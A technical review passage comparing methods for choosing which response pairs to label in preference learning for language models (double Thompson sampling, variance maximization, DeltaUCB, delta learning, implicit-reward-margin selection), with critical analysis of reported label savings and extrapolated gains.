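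### Where the method came from

Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, designed the method for a learner, such as a search engine, that repeatedly shows a user two options from a fixed set and observes which one the user prefers. The learner aims for low regret, the total shortfall from showing options other than the winner. Once it has found the winner, it should therefore compare the winner with itself, which adds no regret but provides no information. Such a comparison is useless to a developer who pays for each label, so Dwaracherla and colleagues added resampling.

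The original method also doesn't assume that each option has a score. It counts wins separately for every pair of options, defines the winner as the option that beats the most others, and uses confidence bounds to exclude unlikely winners. Wu and Liu show why the exclusion is necessary with an example in which option 1 beats every other option 50.1% of the time. Option 2 loses narrowly to option 1 but always beats the rest. Without the exclusion, the algorithm could keep choosing option 2 for a long time, because option 2 tends to win more of the sampled contests.

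This can't happen under the Bradley–Terry model. If option 1 has a higher score than option 2, it beats each of the other options at least as often as option 2 does. The language-model version can therefore leave out this safeguard as long as a single score describes raters' choices. However, Wu and Liu's proof that regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons does not apply here, because it relies on comparing the same few options many times and each new prompt has new responses.

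Melikidze and colleagues use another version of double Thompson sampling, which sometimes lost to random selection in their later tests. They draw each response's reward separately, from a uniform distribution between its lower and upper bounds, rather than drawing a whole ensemble member. They then choose the response with the highest draw. This ignores correlations between the rewards. In the example above, with bounds two standard deviations either side of the average, c would be chosen in about 14% of first draws, although neither member ranks it first. The two versions can therefore perform differently even with the same ensemble.

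### A tenth of the labels

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared double Thompson sampling with three other ways of choosing two of the 100 responses to each prompt. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, and Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, wrote the responses. A simulated rater labeled 32 pairs at a time, and the reward model trained on the new labels before the next batch.

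The alternatives were passive exploration (the random baseline), infomax (the highest ensemble variance) and Boltzmann exploration. Boltzmann exploration used a single reward model with no estimate of uncertainty and drew responses with odds that rose exponentially with their predicted reward. A temperature setting controls how strongly it favors high rewards. Low temperatures worked best, so it mostly compared the responses that the current reward model scored highest.

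The researchers measured success by a best-of-100 win rate. For each of 2,048 new prompts, the reward model picked one of 100 responses, and the simulated rater gave its probability of preferring that response to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Double Thompson sampling had the highest win rate, averaged over five random seeds. Infomax did very well in the early batches but later fell far short of double Thompson sampling, as the example with c would suggest. Double Thompson sampling needed about 90% fewer labels to match passive exploration with 30,000 labels.

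Infomax and double Thompson sampling used the same kind of ensemble, candidates and rater, so the gap in their results is good evidence that the choice of rule matters. Dwaracherla and colleagues also tuned the settings for each rule separately. Infomax benefited from more training steps per batch than the other rules, which began to overfit, so undertraining doesn't explain its result.

The comparison with Boltzmann exploration suggests that concentrating on good responses is not enough. If a single reward model underrates a good response, it may never select that response for comparison again, so the mistake is never corrected. Dwaracherla and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and two responses, the first of which the simulated rater prefers 57.5% of the time. The ensemble's estimate of that rate sometimes fell below 50%, but the upper end of its plausible range stayed above 50%.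 By 40,000 labels, the ensemble rated the first response higher, while the Boltzmann model still rated the second higher. This example covers only one prompt, with a small difference in quality. But better average predictions probably don't explain the ensemble's advantage, since it was no better than a single reward model at predicting individual labels.

### Why the saving was so large

The best-of-100 test suits double Thompson sampling because both involve finding the best of 100 responses. Two random responses are both among the ten best less than 1% of the time, so a reward model trained on passive labels has to rank the top responses mostly from comparisons among ordinary ones. Gleave and Irving tested reward models on ordinary pairs of summaries, where this weakness would matter much less. The difference in tests may explain part of the gap between their null result and a 90% saving.

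The baseline may also have been weak at 30,000 labels. At any point, each reward model trained only on the latest 3,200 labels. Double Thompson sampling was still using all its labels at about 3,000, while passive exploration had discarded almost nine tenths by 30,000, although the discarded labels had already influenced the model's parameters. A conventional reward model trained on all 30,000 together might have done better, which would reduce the saving.

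Every curve seemed to level off by the end of training. Once a baseline has nearly stopped improving, it needs a very large number of extra labels to close even a small gap in win rate. Dwaracherla and colleagues expect the saving to keep growing as people provide more feedback, perhaps by several orders of magnitude with billions of labels, but the plateau makes this prediction hard to judge. They attribute the plateau to the limited capacity of their small reward networks and suggest that larger ones would keep improving.

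### Learning all the rewards or finding the best response

Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should represent the relative quality of all responses, so they object to judging it only by the response it ranks first. Suppose raters would rank three responses in the order a₁, a₂, a₃. A reward model that ranks a₁ first gets a perfect score on such a measure even if it reverses a₂ and a₃.

How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the reward model. In best-of-N, mistakes about poor responses have no effect as long as those responses still score below the best one. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores whatever the language model currently writes, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. If the language model never writes anything as good as a₁ for some prompt, its training depends on the reward model ranking a₂ and a₃ correctly.

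The two goals don't always conflict. Zhao and Jun designed their rule to get every pair right, but it also had the highest average in their best-of-eight test. They did not compare it with double Thompson sampling.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, draw a different distinction, based on who supplies the labels. A chatbot company may ask its users to compare two answers. Those users want good answers, so each poor response makes the chatbot less useful to them. Paid raters don't mind poor responses, and the developer cares only about how good the language model is after training. Double Thompson sampling was designed for labeling by users. In the example above, it shows two responses with an average predicted reward of 2.1, while variance maximization shows a pair that averages 0.9.

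For paid labeling, Liu and colleagues propose a hybrid that chooses the first response by Thompson sampling, then chooses the second to maximize the variance of the predicted preference between the two. In the example, the first response would be a or b, and the second would be c in either case. Every pair therefore includes one good response and a second chosen to make the comparison informative.

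They compared this hybrid with double Thompson sampling and pure variance maximization on summaries of Reddit posts, updating both the language model and the ensemble after each batch of labels. The responses shown during labeling were best with double Thompson sampling and worst with variance maximization. But in tests of the language model's own summaries, the hybrid and variance maximization both improved the model faster than double Thompson sampling did, and the hybrid did best.

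Double Thompson sampling therefore beat variance maximization in one study and lost to it in the other, probably in large part because the studies used the labels differently. Dwaracherla and colleagues never changed the language model and used the labels only to train a reward model that picked among its responses. Liu and colleagues trained the language model directly on the labeled pairs, using methods such as DPO, which raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. When the two responses are very similar, these adjustments partly cancel, so a pair of equally good responses changes the language model less.

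### Variance maximization with a changing language model

In 2026, largely the same Google DeepMind group returned to variance maximization. Asghari and colleagues had a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model write sixteen responses to each prompt, then labeled the one pair of the 120 possible that had the highest variance across 100 ensemble members. They call this method information-directed exploration, and they used it to get their tenfold saving over offline RLHF.

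They don't compare this rule with double Thompson sampling or explain the switch, but differences in the setting may explain it. Sixteen candidates are less likely than 100 to include a very odd response with extreme variance. The language model also improves during training, so it should write fewer responses like c. And its training used the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses, so the reward model needed to recognize poor responses as well as good ones.

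High variance doesn't always mean that one response is right and the other is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for the main reason for a 1933 US government order on gold. Both responses in the highest-variance pair give the same reason but support it differently. A label for that pair would mostly show which style of explanation raters prefer.

### How much of the tenfold saving comes from selection

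Asghari and colleagues compared four procedures, each of which changes something about the one before it.

| Procedure | Source of the responses | Pair sent to the rater | Updates to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Starting model | Two random samples | After all labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Latest retrained model | Two random samples | Retrained from the start every 25,600 labels |
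| Online RLHF | Current model | Two random responses out of sixteen | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | Current model | Highest-variance pair out of sixteen | After every 64 labels |

The last two procedures provide the fairest test of selection. They differ in the shape of the network that outputs the reward, but Asghari and colleagues found that the larger network did not improve the other procedures. The 100 ensemble members train on top of the language model without changing it, so they affect the result only by choosing pairs. Selection can still help in two ways, because the language model trains on each labeled pair directly as well as through the reward model. A pair with a strong contrast may train both models better.

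Offline and online RLHF differ in the response pairs they train on as well as in when they update. For every 64 labels, online RLHF trains the language model on 512 ordered pairs of responses, half of them for prompts that no rater has seen. Three quarters of the 512 pairs combine a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one. Offline RLHF uses 128 ordered pairs for 64 prompts and draws the responses at random. The reward model supplies the training signal for all of these pairs, so the extra ones require more computation but no more labels. The comparison behind the tenfold label saving therefore also includes heavier use of the reward model.

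It also includes the effect of what Asghari and colleagues call an "affirmative nudge", a small positive constant added to the training weight of both responses in a pair. Suppose the reward model gives one response a 70% chance of beating another. Without the nudge, the better response would get a weight of 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. A nudge of 0.05 would change these to +0.25 and −0.15, so training would reinforce the better response more strongly than it discourages the worse one.

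The nudge prevented a collapse in win rate that earlier versions of online RLHF suffered after some number of batches. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and returning to an earlier checkpoint avoided its effects, but both led to lower win rates than the nudge did. Online RLHF uses the nudge with both random and selected pairs, while offline RLHF does not use it, so the nudge contributes to the saving over offline RLHF but not to the gap between random and selected pairs.

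The win-rate curves show a benefit from both online training and selection. Periodic and online RLHF did much better than offline RLHF, and information-directed exploration did better still. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the paper, likewise concludes that online and periodic training help but "do not close the gap".

Asghari and colleagues don't say how many labels online RLHF on random pairs needed to reach the same win rate, so we can't tell exactly how much of the tenfold saving comes from online training and how much from selection. The two contributions multiply, so if online RLHF had needed 60,000 labels, for instance, online training would account for a factor of 3.3 and selection for a factor of 3. If it had needed 30,000, selection would account for a factor of only 1.5.

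Liu and colleagues provide some outside evidence. Their full method needed 50% to 80% fewer labels than online training on ordinary pairs of samples. Part of this saving came from extra training pairs that the ensemble itself labeled. Selection still helped when they removed these pairs and changed only how the method chose pairs to label. A version that kept the language model fixed, as Dwaracherla and colleagues did, stopped improving once the reward model converged.

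These results come from models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters writing short summaries. In most of the experiments, the simulated rater always preferred the response with the higher score, so aleatoric uncertainty could not mislead the ensemble. The method also performed best when GPT-4o-mini, whose choices are less predictable, acted as the rater. A factor of two to five is therefore a reasonable guess for what selection adds to online training in simulation. How much of that gain would remain with human raters depends on how realistic the simulated raters are.

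That factor is smaller than the tenfold saving that Dwaracherla and colleagues found from selection alone. Online training probably provides some of the same benefit without any acquisition function. As the language model improves, even a random pair will usually contain two fairly good responses, so raters compare more of the responses that matter.

Developers who use human raters may be unable to update after every 64 labels. Periodic RLHF is closer to their situation because it updates the language model about seven times over 200,000 labels, similar to the half dozen rounds possible under the vendor contract that Lambert describes. Asghari and colleagues did not test variance maximization with periodic updates, so their results don't show what selection would add for these developers. The results would also be hard for other researchers to reproduce, because the prompts are internal to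 Google and the paper deliberately omits some details of the algorithms.

### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues' thousandfold projection, in which 1 million selected labels match 1 billion offline ones, comes from fitting a curve to each method's win rate:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and the researchers fit a and b separately for each method. The win rate is 50% when n equals a. The exponent b sets how fast the share of comparisons that the trained model loses shrinks as n grows. With b = 0.5, four times as many labels would halve that share.

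Setting the two win rates equal shows how many offline labels match a given number of selected ones:

offline labels = constant × (selected labels)^ρ, where ρ = b for the selective method / b for offline RLHF

The paper's two comparisons are enough to estimate ρ. When the number of selected labels grows 50-fold, from 20,000 to 1 million, the matching number of offline labels grows 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to 1 billion. So ρ = log 5,000 / log 50, or about 2.2. The projection thus assumes that the selective method's exponent is about 2.2 times the offline exponent, and that this ratio holds far beyond the data.

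Small errors in the ratio ρ change the projected gain a lot. If ρ were 10% lower, the projected gain at 1 million labels would be about 430, and if it were 10% higher, about 2,300. If the two exponents were equal, the gain would stay at 10. The same formula implies that the two methods performed equally well at about 2,800 labels, so nearly all of the measured tenfold gain would have to appear between 2,800 and 20,000 labels. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, with one label for each. The projection goes up to five times that many labels for the selective method and 5,000 times that many for offline RLHF.

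The curve also assumes that win rates keep rising toward 100%, which is unlikely. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even a three-point lead gives a win rate of only 95%, and there must be a limit to how good a 9-billion-parameter model's responses can become. All the curves in the 2024 experiment seemed to level off. If offline RLHF leveled off first, it might never match the selective method, however many labels it used, and the gain would have no finite value. If the selective method leveled off first, extra labels would stop increasing its lead. A power law fitted to the rising part of the curves can't show which would happen.

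The projection is also less useful because its baseline is offline RLHF. Collecting a billion offline labels would mean comparing a billion pairs of responses from a starting model that the developer could have improved long before. A forecast for online RLHF on random pairs would be more relevant to choosing which pairs to label, but Asghari and colleagues extrapolate only the offline and information-directed curves. Even a much smaller version of their forecast would be expensive to test. At 200,000 selected labels, the formula predicts about a 150-fold gain, so the offline baseline would need about 30 million labels.

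## Choosing pairs with a large predicted quality gap

Ensemble variance, BALD and D-optimal selection all give low scores to pairs with an obvious winner, because their labels would give a reward model very little information. Several research groups recommend choosing those pairs, arguing that a language model may learn most from a good response paired with a much worse one, even if every rater would agree on which is better.

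### The Delta Learning Hypothesis

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the quality difference within a pair can be enough to improve a model, even if the model already writes better responses than both. The paper's simplest experiment counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with three headings in both responses left the average almost unchanged.

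The same approach worked for general quality. Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate examples but not yet trained on preferences. Two small Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, answered each prompt, and the researchers always labeled the larger model's response as better. DPO on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The standard dataset for this model, which uses responses from much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgments, raised it to 63.0. Relabeling the small models' pairs with GPT-4o changed 19.5% of the labels but did not improve the result.

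Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. The student and its two teachers are each a list of weights, and training moves the student along the better teacher's weights minus the worse teacher's. A teacher that is right 70% of the time has a cosine similarity of 0.59 with the true weights, and one that is right 60% of the time has 0.31, so the difference points toward the true weights. The difference also contains the teachers' errors, but with many features these rarely align with the student's own. With more than 2,000 features, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs would improve a student that is already right 80% of the time. Language models from one family are not random draws, so their errors may do more harm.

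The researchers built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and found that performance rose with the average quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the student worse than before training. In these pairs, both responses were much better than the student's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), training a stronger student to prefer a 7-billion-parameter search model's responses to those of the 3-billion version also lowered the student's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

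### Two rules that look for large gaps

Geng and colleagues' method needs no labels, but it depends on a family of models in which larger models are reliably better. Melikidze and colleagues instead used an ensemble to predict which responses to each prompt differed most in quality. Their two rules use the upper and lower reward bounds described earlier. A penalty keeps each ensemble member's rewards centered on zero. This limits constant offsets between members, which don't change which response a member prefers but could widen the intervals between the bounds.

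Double reverse Thompson sampling draws a reward for every response at random from its interval and takes the response with the highest draw. It then draws again and takes the response with the lowest, repeating the second step if both draws give the same response. DeltaUCB has no random step. It selects the pair with the highest plausible preference probability:

DeltaUCB = σ(first response's upper bound − second response's lower bound)

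This usually means pairing the response that has the highest upper bound with the one that has the lowest lower bound. Suppose four responses have these estimates.

| Response | Estimated reward | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| Q | 2.8 | 2.4 to 3.2 |
| R | 0.0 | −2.0 to 2.0 |
| S | −2.0 | −2.5 to −1.5 |

DeltaUCB selects P and S. Double reverse Thompson sampling selects P or Q as the good response, and selects S as the bad response 97% of the time and R otherwise. Double Thompson sampling almost always selects P and Q. Melikidze and colleagues' version of Infomax selects R and S because the preference probability for that pair has the widest interval.

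The labeler will almost certainly prefer P to S, since P's plausible chance of winning runs from 98.5% to 99.7%. DPO can still learn from the pair because the size of its corrections depends on the model being trained, not on the ensemble. That model starts out identical to its reference copy, so it initially predicts 50% for every pair, and every label produces an equally strong correction to the score difference. The pairs still differ in which responses they push the model toward and away from.

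### What the rules achieved

Melikidze and colleagues used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They generated responses with 30 models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each selection rule chose two responses per prompt, 64 prompts at a time. A simulated rater, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, scored both responses from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average won. They then trained the ensemble on the new labels.

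The researchers used the ensemble only to choose pairs. To evaluate each finished dataset, they trained two separate models on it, both starting from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. One was a reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2. The other was a language model trained with DPO, which they tested on school mathematics (GSM8K), following precise instructions (IFEval) and truthfulness (TruthfulQA). They also tested the language model on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares its responses with those of a reference model.

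The table gives gains over the starting model, which averaged 0.506 on the four downstream tests and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2. The last two columns give the rater's average scores for the winning and losing responses.

| Rule | Downstream mean | RewardBench 2 | Winner's score | Loser's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
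| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 on the downstream mean or 0.02 on RewardBench 2. By that standard, both new rules did better than random selection on both measures, and double Thompson sampling did worse on both. Infomax did worse than random selection on the downstream mean and about the same on RewardBench 2. It mostly chose responses from small, older models, whose quality was the hardest to predict.

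Random selection gave an average gap of 0.96 points, already past the level at which Geng and colleagues' gains stopped growing, yet much larger gaps helped here. The two gaps are calculated differently. Geng and colleagues averaged the difference between two models, counting cases where the smaller model did better as negative. In the table, the winner is by definition the response with the higher score, so even two equally good responses would show a gap if the rater's scores were noisy.

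### Why double Thompson sampling lost

Double Thompson sampling found good responses, as designed, but its losing responses averaged 4.58, higher than the average for winning responses under random selection. DPO then lowered the probability of responses that were probably better than most of what an 8-billion-parameter model writes, much as it did when Geng and colleagues paired the two strongest Qwen models. When double Thompson sampling succeeded in the earlier work by Dwaracherla and colleagues, the labels were used only to train a reward model.

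That doesn't explain the poor result on RewardBench 2, which also tests a reward model. Label noise is one likely cause. Suppose the rater's score for each response is typically off by half a point. A pair whose true gap is 0.27 points would then get the wrong label about 35% of the time, while a pair 2.8 points apart almost never would. The simulated rater agreed with people on only 62.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons. RewardBench 2 also covers factual errors and unsafe responses, and training almost entirely on excellent responses gives a reward model few examples of either.

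### How many labels the rules saved

DPO produced better language models with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either new rule than with 60,000 randomly selected pairs, a label saving of at least 83% to 92%. This saving probably reflects a higher final level of performance more than faster learning, because random selection never reached the same level and might not have with any number of labels.

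AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 57% of double reverse Thompson sampling's advantage over random selection and 68% of DeltaUCB's. Without it, their average gains would be 0.083 and 0.067, compared with 0.036 for random selection, and most of the remaining advantage comes from TruthfulQA. On school mathematics and precise instructions together, DeltaUCB was barely better than random selection. The large share from AlpacaEval 2 matters because a judge model scores that benchmark, and *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that judge models can favor a response for its length or formatting.

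The saving was far smaller for reward modeling, where the new rules needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset, roughly a third fewer. Even that saving is uncertain, because when the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average RewardBench 2 gains were 0.277 for double reverse Thompson sampling and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as random selection's single result of 0.278. The downstream gains held up much better, at 0.114 and 0.101.

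Tuning may explain part of the drop. Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 settings for each selective rule and kept the one that did best on the benchmark, while random selection had no settings to tune. If all 12 were equally good, choosing the highest score would overstate a rule's performance by about 1.6 standard deviations, or 0.04 for double reverse Thompson sampling and 0.02 for DeltaUCB. On three other sets of prompts, the new rules beat random selection on RewardBench 2 in five of six comparisons, usually by 0.02 to 0.04. The new rules therefore plausibly give reward models a small benefit, but one much smaller than the downstream benefit.

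Because the winner of a pair like P and S is predictable, labeling it may add little. Melikidze and colleagues also tested Geng and colleagues' approach, under the name DeltaQwen, which always treats the response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model as better than the one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. It used no labels and had the best downstream mean of any method, 0.137. A developer could let the ensemble label the obvious pairs and send only the doubtful ones to raters, but Melikidze and colleagues did not test this.

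### Other training methods and other pools

DeltaQwen did badly on RewardBench 2, gaining only 0.100. Curci and colleagues offer an explanation. When the same two models write every pair, any difference in their habits predicts the label. If the larger model uses a stylistic feature in a share p of its responses and the smaller one in a share q, a classifier that sees nothing but that feature picks the winner with accuracy

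½ + ½ |p − q|

If the larger model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the smaller one 20%, counting bullet points gives the right label 80% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because it has the same pattern. Training can then reward bullet points instead of quality, as when Llama learned to write headings.

In Curci and colleagues' experiments on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, a dataset of responses from many models raised the average score by 4.8 points, while datasets built from a single pair of models lowered it slightly on average. Geng and colleagues had found no such disadvantage with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, so the effect may depend on the model being trained or on the pair. For most of the models Curci and colleagues tested, using more response models recovered part of the lost performance, even without a judge. DeltaUCB and double reverse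 Thompson sampling draw on 30 models, which should weaken shortcuts based on style but won't remove them where style correlates with quality, for instance if stronger models generally write longer responses.

Melikidze and colleagues also trained language models with two alternatives to DPO. IPO is designed to raise the win rate against a fixed model, and SimPO uses a reward adjusted for length. The table shows the downstream means.

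| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

Changing the training method helped more than changing how pairs were selected. Random selection with SimPO did better than either new rule with DPO. The new rules' lead over random selection shrank to at most 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. In separate tests, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.011 for IPO and 0.015 for SimPO, so only double reverse Thompson sampling with IPO has a lead clearly larger than this variation. The new rules still saved labels, because they approached their best results with far fewer pairs than random selection needed to catch up.

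The gain from double reverse Thompson sampling also depended on which models wrote the responses. Its downstream gain fell from 0.112 with all 30 models to 0.017 with only the 15 largest, which was below the gain from random selection with all 30. The gain was 0.073 with the 15 smallest models and 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest. When all the responses are strong, even the one predicted to be worst is good, so this rule selects the same kind of pair as double Thompson sampling.

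### The case for near-ties

The Fisher-information argument supports labeling near-ties between very different responses. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) makes the related point that no amount of data can determine exactly what a person wants unless it includes decisions where that person is nearly indifferent, though these are probably also the hardest decisions to make.

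Double Thompson sampling's failure is weak evidence against this argument. Its pairs were near-ties because both responses were excellent, and two excellent responses to the same prompt may be very similar. If so, its pairs were less like pair G from the earlier example, where one response is more accurate and the other more detailed, than like pair H, whose label provides little information. Melikidze and colleagues did not test D-optimal selection or Zhao and Jun's rule, which were designed to find pairs like G.

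*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) provides the most direct experimental support for choosing pairs with small gaps. Qi, Xu and Jin computed each response's reward from a model already trained with DPO, then kept the 10% of pairs in which the chosen response had the smallest lead over the rejected one. Across four datasets, training on these pairs beat five other ways of selecting the same amount of data, and it beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases.

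Qi and colleagues attribute this to small gaps producing larger corrections, which follows from the slope of the log-loss. But they usually measured the gap with a separate scoring model, not the model they then trained. The new model starts out predicting no gap for any pair, so its first corrections have equal weights whichever pairs it gets. Another explanation is that the smallest gaps include negative ones, where the scoring model disagrees with the label. Those labels could correct the scoring model's mistakes, although some will be the raters' mistakes.

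### Easy pairs against hard pairs

*Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs with large and small gaps by assuming a perfect reward model that gives the true gap in every pair. Pairs with large gaps consistently gave better results in reward-model training, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The advantage was greatest for small models. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on all the data. The advantage also persisted when the estimated rewards were noisy, which is encouraging because an acquisition function can only predict the gap.

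*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also reports more accurate reward models from training on pairs with large, consistent reward differences. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) selected pairs of solutions to reasoning problems in which one solution's steps followed from each other much better than the other's. Training on 5,000 of these pairs matched or beat training on all 16,500. In a separate test, training on pairs in which both solutions reached the wrong answer still improved the model slightly, so a gap in reasoning quality can help even when neither answer is correct.

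None of these figures measures how many labels a method saves. Qi and colleagues needed to know which response had won to compute its lead, and Lee and colleagues chose among solutions that a judge model had already rated. Such filtering reduces the compute needed to train on data that already has labels or ratings. The results support a selection rule only if it can accurately predict the gaps before anyone labels the pairs, as Melikidze and colleagues' ensemble seems to have done.

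### What could reconcile the findings

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different gaps. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues note that a pair can have a large gap in quality but a small gap according to the model being trained. They propose scoring pairs by how far the model's current gap falls short of the quality gap. A pair would score high if one response is clearly better but the model does not yet favor it. Researchers who prefer large gaps and those who prefer small ones could both want that pair.

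The value of labeling near-ties also depends on label noise. The information argument assumes that a rater's choice near a tie still reflects the small difference between the responses. If a judge's quirks or a tired rater's mistakes decide the label instead, near-ties mostly add errors. *Less is More* (2025) argues that noise reverses labels most easily when the gap is small, and that these reversals shrink the parameters DPO learns. Shen and colleagues used simulated raters that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and so have no such quirks. In their comparison, D-optimal selection beat a rule that chose the largest predicted reward gap.

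The value of large-gap pairs also depends on the training method and the model's size. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) divided UltraFeedback pairs by their score gap and found that ordinary DPO did best on pairs with large gaps, but pairs with small gaps became useful under a different training method. In one of the easiest pairs, the prompt asked for the response "OK"; one model complied and got a 10, while the other offered further help and got a 2. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that difficult pairs made DPO worse for all four models tested, and argue that such pairs exceed what a model of limited capacity can learn. Much larger models may therefore benefit more from difficult pairs than these experiments suggest.

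"Hard" can also refer to the prompt. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* found that GRPO training produced the largest gains with the prompts that were most difficult for the starting model. This is compatible with preferring large gaps, because responses to a difficult prompt can differ greatly in quality.

The spread in quality among the candidate responses may matter most in practice. Melikidze and colleagues' pool included both 0.5-billion-parameter models and some of the strongest open models, so clear contrasts were easy to find. Responses sampled from a single model vary less in quality, and the one with the lowest predicted reward may be one that the model would rarely write. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that pairing the highest-reward response with the lowest-reward one worked less well as they drew more samples from the model being trained. Choosing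 the pair with the largest predicted gap could therefore lose its advantage in online training, where all the candidates come from the current model.

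## Entropy and reward-margin selection in online DPO

DPO gives every response an implicit reward, so the model being trained can predict which pairs have large reward gaps without a separate ensemble. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) used these predictions to choose pairs during training. With a few hundred labels, their rule produced better small models than random selection. Oh and colleagues later tested a version of this rule on newer models and found no consistent gain.

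### Two scores from the model being trained

In online DPO, the current model writes the responses, a rater compares them, and the model trains on the labels before writing more. Muldrew and colleagues' full rule first ranks prompts by the entropy of the model's responses, which measures how varied they are. It estimates the entropy from N sampled responses:

entropy(x) ≈ −(1/N) Σ log π(yₙ | x)

Here π(yₙ | x) is the probability that the current model gives to the n-th response, and N was 8. The rule keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, has the model write two responses to each, and ranks these pairs by their implicit reward margin:

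margin = |r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)|, where r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

π₀ is the frozen reference copy, and β is a constant (0.2 in these experiments). Suppose training has made one response ten times as probable as it was under the reference copy and the other a tenth as probable. Their rewards are then 0.46 and −0.46, the margin is 0.92, and the model predicts that raters prefer the first response 72% of the time.

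For summaries of Reddit posts, each round started with 8,192 random prompts. The method kept the 2,048 with the highest entropy, generated a pair of summaries for each, and sent the 128 pairs with the largest reward margins for labeling.

High entropy is weak evidence that a label would be useful. A request for a poem produces varied responses even when the model can already predict which poems raters prefer. The formula also sums the log probabilities of a response's tokens (the word fragments that a model generates one at a time), so prompts with long responses tend to score higher. If every token has a probability of 50%, a 100-token response contributes 69 to the average and a 10-token response only 6.9.

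Ranking by margin is the opposite of uncertainty sampling, because it selects the pairs whose predicted winner is most certain. Muldrew and colleagues hoped to find confident mistakes, which produce the strongest corrections in DPO. Whether this works depends on how often the confident predictions are wrong. Suppose the model gives its favored response a probability p of winning, and the rater disagrees with probability q. The correction has strength p if the rater disagrees and 1 − p if the rater agrees, so its average strength is

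qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½)

A pair with p = ½ always gets a correction of ½. Confident predictions get larger corrections on average only if they are wrong more than half the time. If the model's 95% predictions are right only half the time, their average correction is also ½, nearly all of it from the mistakes. If they are right 95% of the time, the average falls to about 0.1. The margin rule should therefore help most while the model is badly calibrated, and less as its predictions improve.

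### Gains with a few hundred labels

Muldrew and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to continue movie reviews in a positive tone and an 805-million-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 rated the pairs and judged the results. The win rates below are averages over nine random seeds, comparing the reviews with the starting model's and the summaries with human-written ones.

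| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Margin | Entropy and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

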